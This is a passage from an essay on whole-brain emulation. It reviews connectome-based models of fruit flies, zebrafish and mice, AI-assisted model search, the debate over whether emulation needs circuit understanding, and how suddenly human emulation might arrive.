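Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the connectome, $s_i$ is +1 if neuron $i$ excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a single constant for the whole brain. The team fitted only *W*, choosing it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

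The team then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. One new finding was that a little-understood class of taste neurons suppresses feeding. That accuracy is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, which biologists had already studied closely. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and they can't learn.

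A second team trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect movement in film clips, using the real wiring of about 45,000 neurons. The model reproduced many known properties of the cells. The team trained 50 versions, and Liu notes that two groups had almost equal errors (5.297 and 5.316), although one type of cell preferred opposite directions of movement in the two groups. At most one of the groups can therefore match the fly. *FlyHack* (2026) also tested this model and concluded that the wiring doesn't determine a single mechanism.

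Liu found a more serious problem in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. The model had to remember which of 60 smells went with reward or punishment. When Liu tuned each version freely, the model with real wiring scored nine percentage points higher than the one with shuffled wiring. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, it scored nine points lower. When Liu matched the mix of active cells to what brain imaging suggests, the model with real wiring couldn't learn at all. Flies do learn smells, so the model must be missing something. However Liu tuned the models, though, separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improved learning, and the fly's internal compass depended on its real wiring.

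### The "running fly" of March 2026

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected Shiu's brain model to the visual model and an existing simulated body. These parts exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, but Eon used a handful. Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, moves the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing affects speed or turning. The company calls the visual activity "decorative" because it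 hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

Eon Systems showed that a brain model built from wiring can switch a virtual body between a few behaviours. It did not show a brain model controlling a body in detail, and the company warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough. The model also falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation, which include learning and several interacting chemical signalling systems.

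A more complete fly model would need the circuits outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in June 2026, that shows many local circuits across the nervous system working together to coordinate behaviour. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* uses the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial neural network that controls a simulated body. The network can make the body start walking, go straight and turn. But many kinds of network can learn to walk with training, so this alone doesn't show that real flies walk the same way.

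### Predicting activity in zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once. The ZAPBench dataset contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Modellers compete to predict what the neurons will do next. The best human-designed model for predicting one step ahead took 36 hours to train on 16 powerful graphics chips. It was less successful over longer periods, and extra training on two other fish didn't help.

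AI programs can now write such models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports one that beat every other entry except at predicting a single step ahead, for which its developers ran a separate search. *Aster* (2026) reports that this search reached an error of 0.0176, compared with 0.0182 for the best human design. Aster's own AI program matched the human score in two and a half days, with a model that needed 190 times less computing. The separate search's error was only 3% lower than the human design's, which suggests that better model design alone may not add much accuracy with these data.

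A model can also predict neural activity well while having the wrong internal connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested an AI program that searches for predictive models on a simulated fish with 36 neural units, where every connection was known. The program's best unrestricted model predicted the units' activity very well for the kinds of moving pattern it had trained on, but it failed on a new one and had the wrong connections. When the researchers supplied a list of which connections existed, the search recovered their signs and approximate strengths, and the predictions held for the new pattern.

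They also ran the true circuit without the fish's visual input. Its predictions were worse than those made by assuming that activity would stay at its recent average. A competition that supplies only past activity could therefore rank a wrong model above the right one.

This is encouraging for anyone who has both wiring and recordings. But the test was much easier than a real brain would be, because the researchers had clean measurements of all 36 units 1,000 times a second. Studies of real fish provide some support. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one larva and built a very simple model from the wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other larvae. Januszewski and Jain also describe a 2026 study that combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's brain with other data to produce the most complete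 mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate.

### Models of mouse visual cortex

In 2025 a team published a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network also received the animals' eye movements and running speed. The team trained the network's central part on eight mice, then kept it fixed and retrained only the input and output parts for each new mouse. The adapted network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the new mouse, which means much of what it learned applies across individuals. But it couldn't turn a scan of a dead brain into a model, because it uses no wiring data and needs recordings from every new mouse.

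The Allen Institute's 2020 model was more anatomical, with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Researchers inferred the connections from many experiments and adjusted them until the model's firing resembled recordings. Later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is wired. Another study found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents, and corrected it by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. None of these models, nor the larger simulation on Fugaku, tests whether a scan of one mouse is enough to predict that mouse's activity.

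### Copying cells or understanding circuits

Hanson told Horgan in an interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he expected the technology needed for brain emulation within about a century. He repeated his view that modellers need to understand each type of cell but not the brain as a whole.

This is attractive if the brain builds a huge variety of circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes doubts that it does, and thinks there may be about as many odd kinds of cell and synapse to describe as there are circuits to understand. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites. Many receptors also start chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, at almost any speed. Modellers would have to work out these reactions for every cell type that has such receptors.

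Byrnes also notes that biologists, after decades of work, still can't fully explain a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach system. This example is weaker evidence against Hanson, who says modellers need to reproduce a circuit, not explain it.

The fly results partly support both sides. Shiu's team didn't need a theory of most of the brain, and using a single strength for all synapses was enough to make many correct predictions. But they set that strength using a circuit whose function they already knew, and Liu could tell that the smell-learning model was faulty only because flies are known to learn smells.

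Lueckmann and colleagues' simulated fish suggests a way round the dispute. The AI search corrected its models by comparing them with recordings, which didn't require knowing what the circuit was for. Good enough recordings can therefore substitute for understanding the circuit. But nobody will have recordings of most cells in a human brain, so a human project would need rules for cell behaviour that had already worked in animals. If the emulation still failed, the team would have only behaviour and coarse or very local recordings to help find the fault. So Byrnes's objection is strongest at the last step, unless the rules learned from animals apply to humans almost unchanged.

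A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a way to copy a mouse's behavior without modeling individual cells. Developers would record everything the mouse does with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to behave like it. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The first network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and like the unrestricted fish models, it might fail in new situations. The second would be a general method for deriving function from structure, but nobody has demonstrated it.

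### How suddenly the last model could work

Max Schons, writing in Asimov Press, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years. On optimistic assumptions, a mouse would follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, but he allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. If emulation developed in this order, the public would have years of warning. The emulations would be generic brains assembled from many individuals, not copies of a particular person.

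A general method for inferring function from structure could cut the time between emulating a mouse brain and emulating a human one to months, if the rules that worked in a mouse needed little change and suitable human scans already existed.

Work since 2008 suggests steady progress, at least as far as the mouse. Better models have followed new measurements, and no single discovery has turned a failed brain model into a faithful one. Methods also transfer poorly between species, because animals differ in how they move, how fine their nerve fibres are and which genetic tools work in them. Shiu's fly model came closest to a sudden jump, since it needed only one fitted number once the fly's brain had been mapped. If mammal brains needed as little fitting, working models could quickly follow scans. But the fly model succeeded mainly at short chains from sensation to action, and an emulated worker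 would have to think, remember and learn for months.

Outsiders could watch for a method of this kind by asking modellers to predict an animal's activity from its scan alone, using stimuli that played no part in building the model. Rising scores would be a warning, although nobody knows what score a human emulation would need. Learning rules could still cause a surprise, because a model can pass short tests of activity without them. Researchers could look for these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. By a rough 2026 estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

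AI also makes it easier to study what circuits do. *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) describes giving a language model the fly's wiring and the published functions of some cell types, and asking it to suggest what each of the other types does. Byrnes thinks emulation requires this kind of work. If AI can do it well, understanding thousands of circuits may no longer take decades, though laboratories would still have to check the suggestions.

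As Schons argues, AI will speed up laboratory work less than model-building, so its effect on how suddenly emulation arrives depends on what laboratories have already measured. If the data needed for a human model already existed, AI could reduce years of model-building to weeks. If the data lacked a crucial molecule or learning rule, even a very capable AI could not complete the model without new experiments.
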